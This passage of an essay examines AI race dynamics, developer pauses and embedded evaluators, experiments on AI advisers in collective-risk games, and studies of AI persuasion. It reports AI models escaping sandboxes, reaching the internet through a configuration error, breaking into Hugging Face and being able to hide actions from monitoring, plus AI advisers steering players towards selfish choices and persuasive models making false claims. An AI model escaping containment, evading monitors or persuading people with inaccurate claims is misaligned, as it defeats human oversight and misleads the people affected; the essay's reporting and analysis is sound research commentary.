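The companies that build AI may be in such a trap themselves. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, more teams and more enmity between them increase the danger, and it can also increase when teams know about one another's progress.

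A version with two teams shows why. Let *s* be the chance that a team's AI is safe, and suppose that lowering *s* from 1 to 0 by dropping every precaution moves a team forward by one unit. Team A leads by *Δ* units. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and its rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If A builds with safety *s*, B can overtake it by accepting a safety level just below *s* − *Δ*. B gains from this if *s* − *Δ* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* > *Δ*/*e*. To stay ahead, A must therefore keep its safety at or below *Δ*/*e*.

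If A leads by 0.2 and enmity is 1, meaning that each team thinks its rival's victory as bad as a disaster, A can take only enough precautions for a 20 per cent chance of safety. If enmity falls to 0.25, the chance rises to 80 per cent. If the teams are level, any enmity reduces it to zero. B can calculate how far to cut its precautions only because it knows how far ahead A is. Monitoring makes an agreement easier to sustain when it shows that a rival has kept its promises. But if it shows that the rival is slightly ahead, it gives a team a reason to cut corners.

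Anthropic's behaviour in February 2026 fits this model well. The company had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and Boeree had praised the policy as a step in the right direction. Anthropic then removed the promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. When several developers are close together, none has a significant lead, so a rule like this would not make any of them pause.

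This is good evidence for the trap, because Anthropic gave up a demanding commitment and its new rule refers directly to its rivals. The evidence would be stronger if the old commitment had ever forced Anthropic to stop. A promise that has not yet required any sacrifice is easy to make, and a company can use competition as an excuse for dropping it.

### Is it really a race?

Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, thinks the comparison with an arms race may be wrong. In a 2023 TIME article, she wrote that one side could win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. She compares the developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One of them thinks sprinting might break the ice and drown everybody, but sprints anyway because someone else might do it less carefully. Whether sprinting makes sense depends on how much safer it is for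 the crowd to go slowly, how much a second runner adds to the danger, and how bad it is to arrive second.

In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) distinguishes what people are doing from what is in their interest. Several cities may be hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates, but that does not make it wise to have the biggest horse. She thinks the distinction matters because people use the AI race to justify imposing large risks on others and giving up on agreements with rivals they assume cannot be persuaded to stop.

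Her objection amounts to a claim about the payoffs. If racing alone is so dangerous that *T* is only 2 while *R* is 3, a company that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to cheat. It might still race out of fear that the rival will, but better information and some trust would solve that problem. If a second racer makes disaster much more likely, racing is a mistake even when the company's rival races.

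Grace's objection is strongest where the danger falls on the racers themselves, as it would if they lost control of their AI. It is weaker for most of the harms that Alexander and Schmachtenberger describe, because those fall on people other than the competitors. Grace also acknowledges that a company's payoffs can differ from society's. Whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter to most people, but it matters a great deal to the companies' investors. Developers also act on what they believe about the payoffs, so mistakenly believing they are in a race can produce the same behaviour as a real one.

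The criticism has spread to policy circles. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that the race metaphor implies a finish line and leads American officials to treat every decision as a zero-sum sprint, without the cost-benefit analysis that other technologies receive. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School, collects objections from people in diplomacy, national security, economics and other fields.

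### Pauses that cost something

OpenAI held back alone twice in 2026, so short-term incentives do not always stop a developer from doing so. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test a model. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it stopped part of this training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

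The second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found before resuming training on 1 October.

These pauses delayed OpenAI's most advanced work while its rivals were free to continue, so companies cannot be as trapped by competition as the strongest advocates of that view suggest. But both pauses were short, and both followed failures of control at OpenAI itself, when it was already under scrutiny because its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Another break-in could have driven away customers or brought regulation, so pausing may also have been OpenAI's best short-term choice. The pauses are much weaker evidence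 that a company would stop for a danger that nobody had noticed yet, or one that would harm only other people.

### Promises and evaluators

The September call to "pace the frontier" consisted mostly of public statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September asking for slower development of the most advanced models. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside the companies, then industry-wide coordination on pace, then global cooperation. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed the idea of evaluators. President Trump also encouraged it in a voluntary accord with the largest companies. Public agreement between rivals has some value if each was unwilling to slow down only because it doubted the other would, but a company that intended to race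 would have said the same things.

Anthropic has since carried out the first step. On 15 October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes the terms. Six METR employees have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, privileged legal correspondence or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can remove passages in a few narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can say publicly if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much.

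This is less of a sacrifice for Anthropic than a pause, since its training can continue at full speed, but it still puts some pressure on the company. The evaluators may publish something embarrassing, and people would notice if Anthropic sent them away. They also learn what precautions a company takes without passing its model designs to competitors, which helps an agreement. It is still unclear whether they will change anything. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such arrangements may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on real decisions. Apollo is one of the small groups that do this work, so it has an interest in better terms, but its conditions are reasonable.

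OpenAI has moved more slowly. In October it fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators; OpenAI disputes this. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. He thinks it may well satisfy the weaker White House accord. If he is right, OpenAI scaled back its promise within about two months, before any rival had visibly broken its own.

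Outside reviewers have already found problems that a public statement would not reveal. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times. One could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the repairs.

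The September pause also shows how little outsiders can see. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. In the repeated game, most agreements can hold if breaches are discovered within three weeks, but OpenAI had broken no agreement and chose to announce that it had resumed. A company secretly breaking a joint pause would not announce it, so its rivals would need someone inside the company to tell them. Evaluators with daily access could do that, but by the end of November the leading developers do not seem to have agreed on any joint limit for them to check.

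## What happens in experiments when AI joins a group facing a shared risk?

The pauses and promises of 2026 can't show how much AI itself weakened cooperation, because no one can observe the same companies that year without AI to compete over. Experiments can make a similar comparison on a small scale. Researchers put volunteers in groups, pay them based on their choices, and give AI to only some of the groups. Many of these experiments use the collective-risk game, in which a group's members must together contribute a set amount or probably lose what they kept.

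Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the game in 2008 as a model of climate change. Each of six players started with €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, the players kept their remaining money, and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, the players had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing what they had left, depending on the group.

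A player who pays a fair share of €20 in a successful group keeps €20. If nobody pays, each player can expect to keep €4 at the highest risk (90 per cent), €20 at the middle one and €36 at the lowest, so paying is clearly worthwhile only at the highest risk. Even then, only about half the groups reached the target, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*. Players gave more when the risk was higher, but most groups missed the target by a small margin, as Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012) note in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*. That is the worst possible result, because the players have paid and will probably lose the rest of their money too.

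### Two stable outcomes

*AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (Møller, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) used a version that is easier to analyse because each round stands alone. Five players receive ten tokens each and decide how many to give. If the group gives at least 30, the players keep their remaining tokens. If it gives less, there is an 80 per cent chance of a fictional flood that makes them all lose that round's tokens.

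Suppose everyone gives six tokens and keeps four. If one player gives less, the group misses its target. That player would do best to give nothing, but a 20 per cent chance of keeping ten tokens is worth only two on average. Now suppose nobody gives anything, so each player expects two tokens. One player cannot reach the target of 30 alone, even by giving all ten, so any contribution would be wasted. Both outcomes are stable because no player gains by changing alone, although the first is worth twice as much to everyone.

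Some unequal outcomes are stable too. If two players give eight tokens, two give seven and the fifth gives nothing, the group reaches exactly 30 and the free rider keeps all ten. The others can't do better by giving less, because the group would then fail. A stable outcome that reaches 30 can have only one complete free rider, because nobody gains by giving more than eight, and three players who give eight each reach only 24.

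A player's best choice therefore depends on what the others seem likely to do. Let *p* be the chance that the other four will give 24 tokens between them, and suppose that otherwise they will fall too far short for one player to make up the difference. Giving six then yields 4 × (*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*)) tokens on average, and giving nothing yields two, so giving is better if *p* is above 37.5 per cent. In the disease network described earlier, each country gained by not paying, regardless of what the others did. In this game, a player who is confident that the others will give has a selfish reason to give too, so cooperation depends partly on what players expect of each other.

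An adviser could therefore help or ruin a group without changing anybody's payoffs. Experiments without AI suggest that talking helps. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that groups did better when players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected. Determined free riders did not respond to these messages, but cooperative players kept contributing for longer when the group had fallen behind.

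### Advisers that ask for more, and advisers that ask for less

Møller and colleagues had 1,283 people play 307 games of five rounds each. In the control groups, players only chose how much to contribute. In the other groups, each player made a first choice, then either read a fixed message in favour of giving more or chatted with a language model for at least 30 seconds. The player then confirmed or changed the choice. Some of the AI advisers had instructions to encourage giving, and others to discourage it. Some also received the player's result on a test of concern for other people's rewards, and fitted their arguments to it.

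| Influence on each player | Targets met per game, out of five | Average contribution in tokens | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.75 | 6.30 | $0.68 |
| Fixed message | 3.76 | 6.35 | $0.70 |
| Cooperative AI | 4.29 | 6.62 | $0.72 |
| Cooperative AI, personalised | 4.20 | 6.57 | $0.71 |
| Selfish AI | 2.54 | 5.62 | $0.54 |
| Selfish AI, personalised | 2.04 | 5.41 | $0.49 |

The fixed message made almost no difference over the whole game, so the chance to reconsider probably did little by itself. The effect came from the conversation with the AI. Groups met 75 per cent of their targets without AI, about 85 per cent with a cooperative adviser and 41 per cent with the personalised selfish adviser.

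Contributions changed much less than success did, because the groups were close to the threshold, where small changes can decide the outcome. The control groups gave 31.5 tokens a round on average, only 1.5 more than they needed. With the personalised selfish AI, the average fell to about 27. Every player in those groups had a selfish adviser, but a saboteur would probably not need to reach them all, because an average control group would miss its target if one member gave two tokens fewer a round.

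The selfish AI was instructed to present low contributions as the way to earn more, but it reduced people's earnings. Each player would earn a $1.00 bonus if all five gave six tokens in every round, and could expect $0.50 if nobody ever gave anything. Players with the personalised selfish adviser earned $0.49, about the same as if nobody had contributed.

The cooperative effect also faded sooner, after the first round, while the selfish effect remained statistically significant in all five. With only about 50 games in each condition, a modest benefit may have continued undetected. But the difference has a plausible explanation. Members have less reason to trust one another after their group misses its target, and they have a reason to give less after it succeeds with tokens to spare. One player reasoned that since the group had reached 31 tokens when he gave eight, seven would probably still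 be enough.

Møller and colleagues conclude that selfish behaviour may be easier to entrench than cooperation. Their evidence that selfish AI has a larger effect is weaker than it looks, because the selfish AI suggested larger changes. It usually suggested giving two or three tokens less, while the cooperative AI suggested giving about one more. Contributions fell by 0.7 to 0.9 tokens with the selfish AI and rose by about 0.3 with the cooperative AI, so each token of suggested change shifted contributions by roughly 0.3 tokens in either direction. Groups also had more room to get worse than to improve. The control groups met 3.75 targets out of five, which left 1.25 to gain and 3.75 to lose. The better of two cooperative advisers achieved 43 per cent of the possible gain, and the worse of two selfish advisers caused 46 per cent of the possible loss. The difference in how long the effects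 lasted is harder to dismiss, though the selfish AI's larger initial push may have contributed to it.

Other experiments have mostly found that AI advice does little for cooperation. Møller and colleagues cite several, including *Norms in Conflict: Why AI Advisors Fail to Improve Human Coordination* (Qiao, Tabarrok and colleagues, 2026). Møller and colleagues suspect that the advice failed in many of these studies because the AI supplied missing information and did not try to persuade anyone. This fits the payoffs in their own game, in which a player can understand the rules perfectly and still give nothing because the others seem unreliable.

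### Handing the game to a program

Players who listen to an adviser still make their own decisions, and can lose their nerve mid-game. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022), some people instead chose a program to play all ten rounds for them. The game was almost the same as Milinski's, with six players and a 90 per cent risk. The programs followed simple rules, such as always giving two units or giving more when the others gave less.

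| Who played | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| People | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| Programs that people picked from five | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Programs that people adjusted themselves | 7 of 8 (87.5%) |
| People and programs together | 11 of 16 (69%) |

The participants wrongly expected programs to contribute less than people. Fernández Domingos and colleagues think delegation worked as a commitment, because someone who has chosen a generous program before the first round can't withdraw out of temptation or disappointment. But the samples were small, and if delegation had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least this large between groups that delegated and groups that didn't about one time in six.

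A larger experiment was less encouraging. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, had 460 people play in groups of four, either directly or through programs they set up themselves. In the first game, 42 of the 71 groups that delegated reached the target (59 per cent), compared with 37 of the 44 groups that played directly (84 per cent). The gap came mainly from the version where members could give any whole number from zero to four, in which 91 per cent of the groups that played directly succeeded. When the only choices were zero, two and four, delegators contributed more than people who played for themselves, but were no more likely to succeed.

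The programs often missed the target because nobody could correct them during the game. People who play directly can see in the eighth round that the group is four units short and make up the difference. A program set up in advance may stop just below the target or go well beyond it. When there were three choices, delegating groups contributed about 92 units on average in the first game, though they needed only 80. In a surprise second game, they reprogrammed their agents and contributed just under 80 on average.

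Delegation did help people recover from failure. After failing in the first game, members of groups that had delegated contributed more in the second, while groups that had played directly tended to give even less.

The risk in this experiment was 50 per cent, so a player who paid a fair share in a group that succeeded could expect to keep the same amount as a player in a group that paid nothing. That may help explain why commitment achieved less here than in the 2022 experiment, where failure was much more costly. How well commitment works also depends on the strategy people commit to. In experiments where people choose someone else to decide how much to give, they often choose selfish representatives and let them take the blame.

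### Knowing that somebody else has AI

AI might also affect people who never use it, if they trust others less for using it. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, tested this at the University of Bonn with a public goods game. Each of four players has 20 tokens. A token kept pays its owner one coin, while a token given to the group pays all four players 0.4 coins each. Giving a token therefore costs the giver 0.6 coins whatever the others do, but raises the group's total by 0.6. Each player earns 32 coins if everyone gives everything and 20 if nobody gives.

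None of the 161 people in the comparison could use AI. The researchers told half of them that nobody else in their group could either, and the other half that some members might use it. The first half gave 9.53 tokens on average and the second half gave 7.39, or 22 per cent less.

The participants also played a game in which each divided 20 hours between a private project and a joint one. The joint project paid every member according to the fewest hours anyone put in. Atella-Suri and Kube had predicted that AI would help, because even a selfish player does best when everyone works hard, and an AI might point this out. Instead, average effort fell by 18 per cent, from 12.62 hours to 10.40, when others might use AI.

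People in the second half also felt less close to members who might use AI. In the public goods game, they did not clearly expect others to give less, but they thought others would consider smaller contributions acceptable. However, the experiment did not compare AI with any other advantage. Participants learned that a rule applied to them but not to everyone else, and they might have reacted the same way if the others had been allowed to use a calculator or ask an economist.

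Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, found a similar reaction among 3,552 people in two-player games. Fairness, trust, trustworthiness, cooperation and coordination all fell when a language model made the partner's decisions. According to Atella-Suri and Kube, this happened only when players knew the AI was deciding, not when they were unsure whether they faced a person or an AI. They also describe an earlier experiment in which bots obtained more cooperation than people did, but lost this advantage when players learned they were bots. Disclosing the use of AI can therefore make cooperation harder in the short run, although concealing it would damage trust much more if people found out.

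An experiment with larger groups found no such reaction. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, put three people and one bot in each group for ten rounds of a public goods game. They told some groups the bot was an AI and others that it was human. The label changed average contributions by 0.4 tokens out of 100, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than five tokens. People responded mainly to how much the group had given in the previous round.

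The players saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what the bot had done. A bot that always gave everything and one that never gave anything affected them similarly. The experiment is therefore good evidence that merely having an AI in a group doesn't necessarily reduce cooperation, but weak evidence about how people respond when they can see an AI taking advantage of them. Mutzner and colleagues point out that other researchers found less cooperation when players believed all their partners were machines. Having two other people in the group may have made the AI seem less important.

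### Cars that swerve by themselves

AI can also change the game itself. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had pairs of people use the internet to drive small robotic cars towards each other on a single-lane road. Players earned more if they arrived faster, but at least one had to swerve onto slower ground to avoid a crash. Over ten rounds, a pair could share the delay by taking turns.

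Suppose two drivers each earn ten points for a clear run, lose four for swerving and get nothing if they crash. If they take turns swerving, each averages eight points a round. Now suppose both cars have a system that prevents a crash by swerving at the last moment, which loses only three points. Going straight then earns ten points if the other driver swerves and seven if the other driver goes straight, while choosing to swerve earns six in either case. Both drivers therefore do better by going straight whatever the other does, and each ends up with seven points a round instead of eight.

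The results were close to this prediction. One driver gave way to the other in 35 per cent of rounds with manual cars, 49 per cent with automatic braking, which stopped the car but left the driver to decide what to do next, and 5 per cent with automatic steering. When players could send the messages "Go ahead" and "Thank you!", turn-taking rose from about 5 to 25 per cent of rounds with manual cars but remained at zero with automatic steering.

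The change in payoffs was probably not the only cause. In cars with both systems, an automatic swerve cost more than a voluntary one, so taking turns was again the best arrangement. But drivers took turns in only 5 per cent of rounds, even when they could send messages. In a smaller experiment with 15 pairs, the researchers switched automatic steering off after five rounds, but drivers did not give way more often afterwards.

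Automatic steering reduced cooperation, but it also raised players' earnings. When players could send messages, they earned about 65 cents a round with automatic steering, compared with 56 in manual cars. On average, players with automatic steering earned more than even the pairs who successfully took turns.

The same thing can happen in the collective-risk game. If AI protected each player so well that missing the target brought only a 50 per cent chance of loss, giving nothing would leave a player with five tokens on average, more than the four each keeps when everyone gives six. Cooperation would no longer be stable, and the players would be better off without it. But a real flood also harms people who have no such protection and no part in the decision, and protecting the decision-makers could make matters worse for them.

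### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement arises because the experiments use different games. In the Bonn public goods game, keeping a token is always more profitable, so cooperation depends on generosity or a sense of what others consider right, and a small loss of goodwill reduces cooperation. In a collective-risk game with a high risk, players can also cooperate out of self-interest. An AI can help there by persuading selfish players that the others will contribute, but in the public goods game this would give them no selfish reason to contribute. This fits Møller and colleagues' finding that the personalised cooperative AI, which told selfish players that giving was a form of insurance, raised their contributions. Among players who were already cooperative, only the selfish AI made a clear difference.

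Feedback also matters. The Bonn participants decided once, without seeing what anyone else had done, so the possibility that others were using AI was one of the few things they knew about the rest of the group. Participants in Mutzner and colleagues' study saw the group's total after every round and could judge the group by its behaviour. If this explanation is right, suspicion of AI should do the most damage in new relationships and in talks where nobody can check what the others are doing, and less where the parties have a record of each other's behaviour.

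How much freedom the AI leaves people also seems to matter, but more freedom can either help or hurt cooperation. Automatic braking left the decision to drivers and encouraged them to give way, while automatic steering made the decision for them, and they stopped giving way. In the collective-risk game, giving up control sometimes helped people keep to a generous plan and sometimes prevented them from correcting an error.

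Simple bots can improve cooperation. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which a few bots that behaved partly at random helped human groups coordinate, and others in which partners who always cooperated kept cooperation stable among more selfish people. In Fernández Domingos and colleagues' experiment, however, groups that mixed people with programs selected from successful groups succeeded only about as often as groups of people alone.

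### When AI agents play one another

As people hand more decisions to AI, more negotiations may take place between AI agents. Their behavior could depend heavily on which company made them. Atella-Suri and Kube described their games to two chatbots 100 times each and asked for advice. In the public goods game, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended giving nothing in 95 cases, so its average recommendation was at most one token. Gemini 3 Fast recommended giving all 20 tokens in 54 cases and nothing in 43, for an average of at least 10.8, which is more than the human participants gave.

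Unlike some of the advisers in Møller and colleagues' study, ChatGPT had not been instructed to be selfish. Its advice is correct for a player who cares only about money, but if four agents all follow it, each earns 20 coins instead of a possible 32.

Mixing the two systems could be worse in the game with the joint project. ChatGPT recommended zero hours in 81 cases out of 100, and Gemini recommended the full 20 in 95. Gemini's usual advice is good when all four players follow it, but suppose that three follow it and one follows ChatGPT's. The joint project pays nothing, because one member put in no hours. The three who worked earn nothing, while the fourth keeps 20 coins.

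Li and Shirado (2025) found in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* that models that reason at length before answering cooperated less than models that don't, and that groups with more of these reasoning models earned less in total. A model that reasons longer about a public goods game is more likely to conclude that giving never raises its own payoff. The result may not carry over to the collective-risk game, where careful reasoning supports giving if the others seem likely to give. Still, it suggests that cooperation won't necessarily improve as AI becomes more capable.

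One remedy is to change the rules for how the agents interact. CoopEval, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers four such changes: contracts, mediation, repetition and reputation. The Bonn public goods game shows how each could work in principle.

An agent that keeps all 20 tokens while the other three give everything earns 44 coins, 12 more than if it had also given everything. A contract with a fine of more than 12 coins would make this unprofitable. A mediator can also discourage keeping the tokens, without a fine. Each agent can choose to let the mediator play for it. The mediator gives all their tokens if all four agree, and none if any agent refuses. An agent that refuses then earns at most 20 coins and one that agrees can earn 32, so agreeing is the better choice. If the game repeats and one defection permanently ends cooperation, the condition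 from the previous section gives a minimum weight on the future (*δ*) of 0.5.

Reputation can work when partners keep changing, as long as they can look up how an agent behaved before. But an owner could delete an agent with a bad record and start another under a new name, so the record would have to follow the owner. For the other remedies to work, somebody must collect the fine and all the agents must trust the mediator. The mediator's rule also becomes fragile in large groups, because a single refusal stops everyone from contributing.

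### From small payments to governments

The size of an effect in these games is a poor guide to its size in diplomacy. In Møller and colleagues' game, a player could earn at most 50 cents a round. Governments take months to decide about sums that affect millions of people, and they answer to voters, companies and armed forces. They also have ways of cooperating that most of these experiments exclude, such as treaties, threats, side payments and long negotiations. A minister who received the selfish AI's advice would probably hear objections from other advisers before acting on it.

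The games are more useful for testing mechanisms. Mutzner and colleagues' result is a counterexample to the claim that any use of AI destroys trust, even though the stakes were small. The behavior of the drivers who had both systems is evidence that people don't always cooperate when cooperation pays best. Experiments can also expose a bad idea before it does harm. A government that planned to let AI agents negotiate emissions targets without human correction would have good reason to look at Terrucha and colleagues' results first.

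The target is usually unknown in real shared risks. Players who need 30 tokens can agree on six each, but nobody knows exactly how much warming would set off a particular disaster. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) points out that an uncertain target leaves a group without an obvious point to coordinate on. It cites experiments in which cooperation depended on whether researchers had narrowed the uncertainty enough. An AI that improved forecasts might therefore do more for cooperation than one that urged people to be generous.

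The model also shows why a country's size matters. A selfish party gains from contributing only if the chance that its contribution decides the outcome, multiplied by the risk of loss, is greater than the share of its wealth it must give. If the risk is 80 per cent and the contribution costs a tenth of a country's wealth, the country needs more than a 12.5 per cent chance of being decisive. The United States or China might reasonably believe it has such a chance, but a small country could not, and would need another reason to pay, such as a treaty or pressure from its neighbours.

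The games are also short. Han and colleagues list the link between brief experiments and long-term change among the field's open questions. A five-round game can't show whether people eventually learn to ignore a selfish adviser, or whether a generation that grew up with such advisers would consider selfishness normal.

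## Does AI damage or repair the shared facts that joint action needs?

Players in the collective-risk games knew how likely the disaster was and could see how much their group had given. Voters and governments have to judge both from other people's accounts. They will act together on a danger only if enough of them believe it is real, expect others to believe it too, and trust reports about who is doing their part.

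### How doubt stops cooperation

In Møller and colleagues' game, failure brought an 80 per cent risk of losing everything. Giving six of ten tokens made sense if a player saw more than a 37.5 per cent chance that the others would give enough. Suppose false stories persuade this player that the risk is only 70 per cent. Keeping all ten tokens looks less dangerous, so the player needs to be about 64 per cent sure that the others will give enough. If the perceived risk falls to 60 per cent, giving has no advantage even if the player is certain that the others will give enough.

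False stories can also exaggerate how much people must give up to help. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) reports that climate disinformation has shifted towards exaggerating how much climate action affects people's lives. A player who judges the danger accurately but thinks a fair share is seven tokens instead of six needs to be 58 per cent sure that the others will contribute.

People who accept both the danger and the cost may still do nothing because they think few others agree. Suppose 1,000 people comment online on a planned flood defence, and 700 support it. If somebody adds 600 fake comments opposing it, support appears to fall from 70 to 44 per cent, although no real person has changed their mind.

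People who suspect that some reports are fake trust genuine ones less. Suppose a player thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the others have paid, then receives a report that they have. If such reports are right 90 per cent of the time, the player should raise the estimate to 75 per cent. But if the player suspects that half of all reports are fabricated to show that the others have paid, whether or not they have, the estimate should rise only to 36.5 per cent, just too low to justify paying. This happens even if every report is genuine. Suspicion also helps cheats, who can dismiss a true accusation as fake.

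Fabricated evidence does less damage where people can check it quickly. In May 2023 a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media and American share prices briefly dipped, according to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025). Officials soon confirmed that there had been no explosion. Nobody could check as quickly whether a foreign laboratory had leaked a virus, or whether a rival had secretly trained a larger AI model.

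### AI against champion debaters

The best evidence that AI can change minds comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further AI moved it.

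| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's extra shift |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 of the best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, were well placed to succeed. They chose the proposals, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Before their second attempt, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. This coaching did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

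AI won mainly by writing more. It wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of that persuader's claims that were false.

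Typing suits AI better than it suits canvassers, who normally work face to face, so the result may not hold in person. A fourth experiment suggests that the effect goes beyond survey answers. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

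Most of the influence faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the political conversations, 2,782 people responded. AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the fundraising chat, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave. Repeated conversations might make a change of opinion last, but the study didn't test this.

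### Why persuasive AI is less accurate

An earlier and much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested what makes some AI systems more persuasive than others. In it, 19 models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, including climate policy. Talking with GPT-4o moved opinion 41 per cent more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and 36 to 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

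Tailoring an AI's arguments to each person, which many people fear, added less than half a point to their persuasive effect on average. Instructing a model to give facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. The researchers estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

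The researchers also made a small open-weight Llama model more persuasive at low cost. They trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies, which raised the Llama model's effect from about six points to nine. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with modest resources could therefore build its own persuasive system, so restricting the best commercial models would give only partial protection.

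Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. Overall, 81 per cent of claims were accurate, but for the more persuasive version of GPT-4o the figure was 62 per cent when it was told to use facts and evidence, and 78 per cent when it was given other instructions. The false claims do not seem to be what made it persuasive, because telling a Llama model to make up information did not make it more convincing. Perhaps a model that has to produce many facts quickly runs out of accurate ones. If so, developers who compete on persuasion would make their AI less truthful without intending to, as El and Zou found with simulated audiences.

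### Does the truth have an advantage?

The most hopeful result comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), which tested whether AI could weaken false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average and had not recovered two months later. People who hold such theories have often heard the standard rebuttals, but probably no one has patiently answered their own reasons.

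Later studies support the main finding. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the conversations also work when people think they are talking to a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), by a separate team, found that they work on health conspiracies despite people recognising the chatbot as AI. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to theories about events still unfolding. However, people do not seem to learn a general skill from the conversations, as *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* found no lasting improvement in their ability to tell true from false by themselves.

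In all these conversations the AI argued for the accurate side, so they can't show whether being right made it more persuasive. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having AI argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. The 3,996 American participants rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

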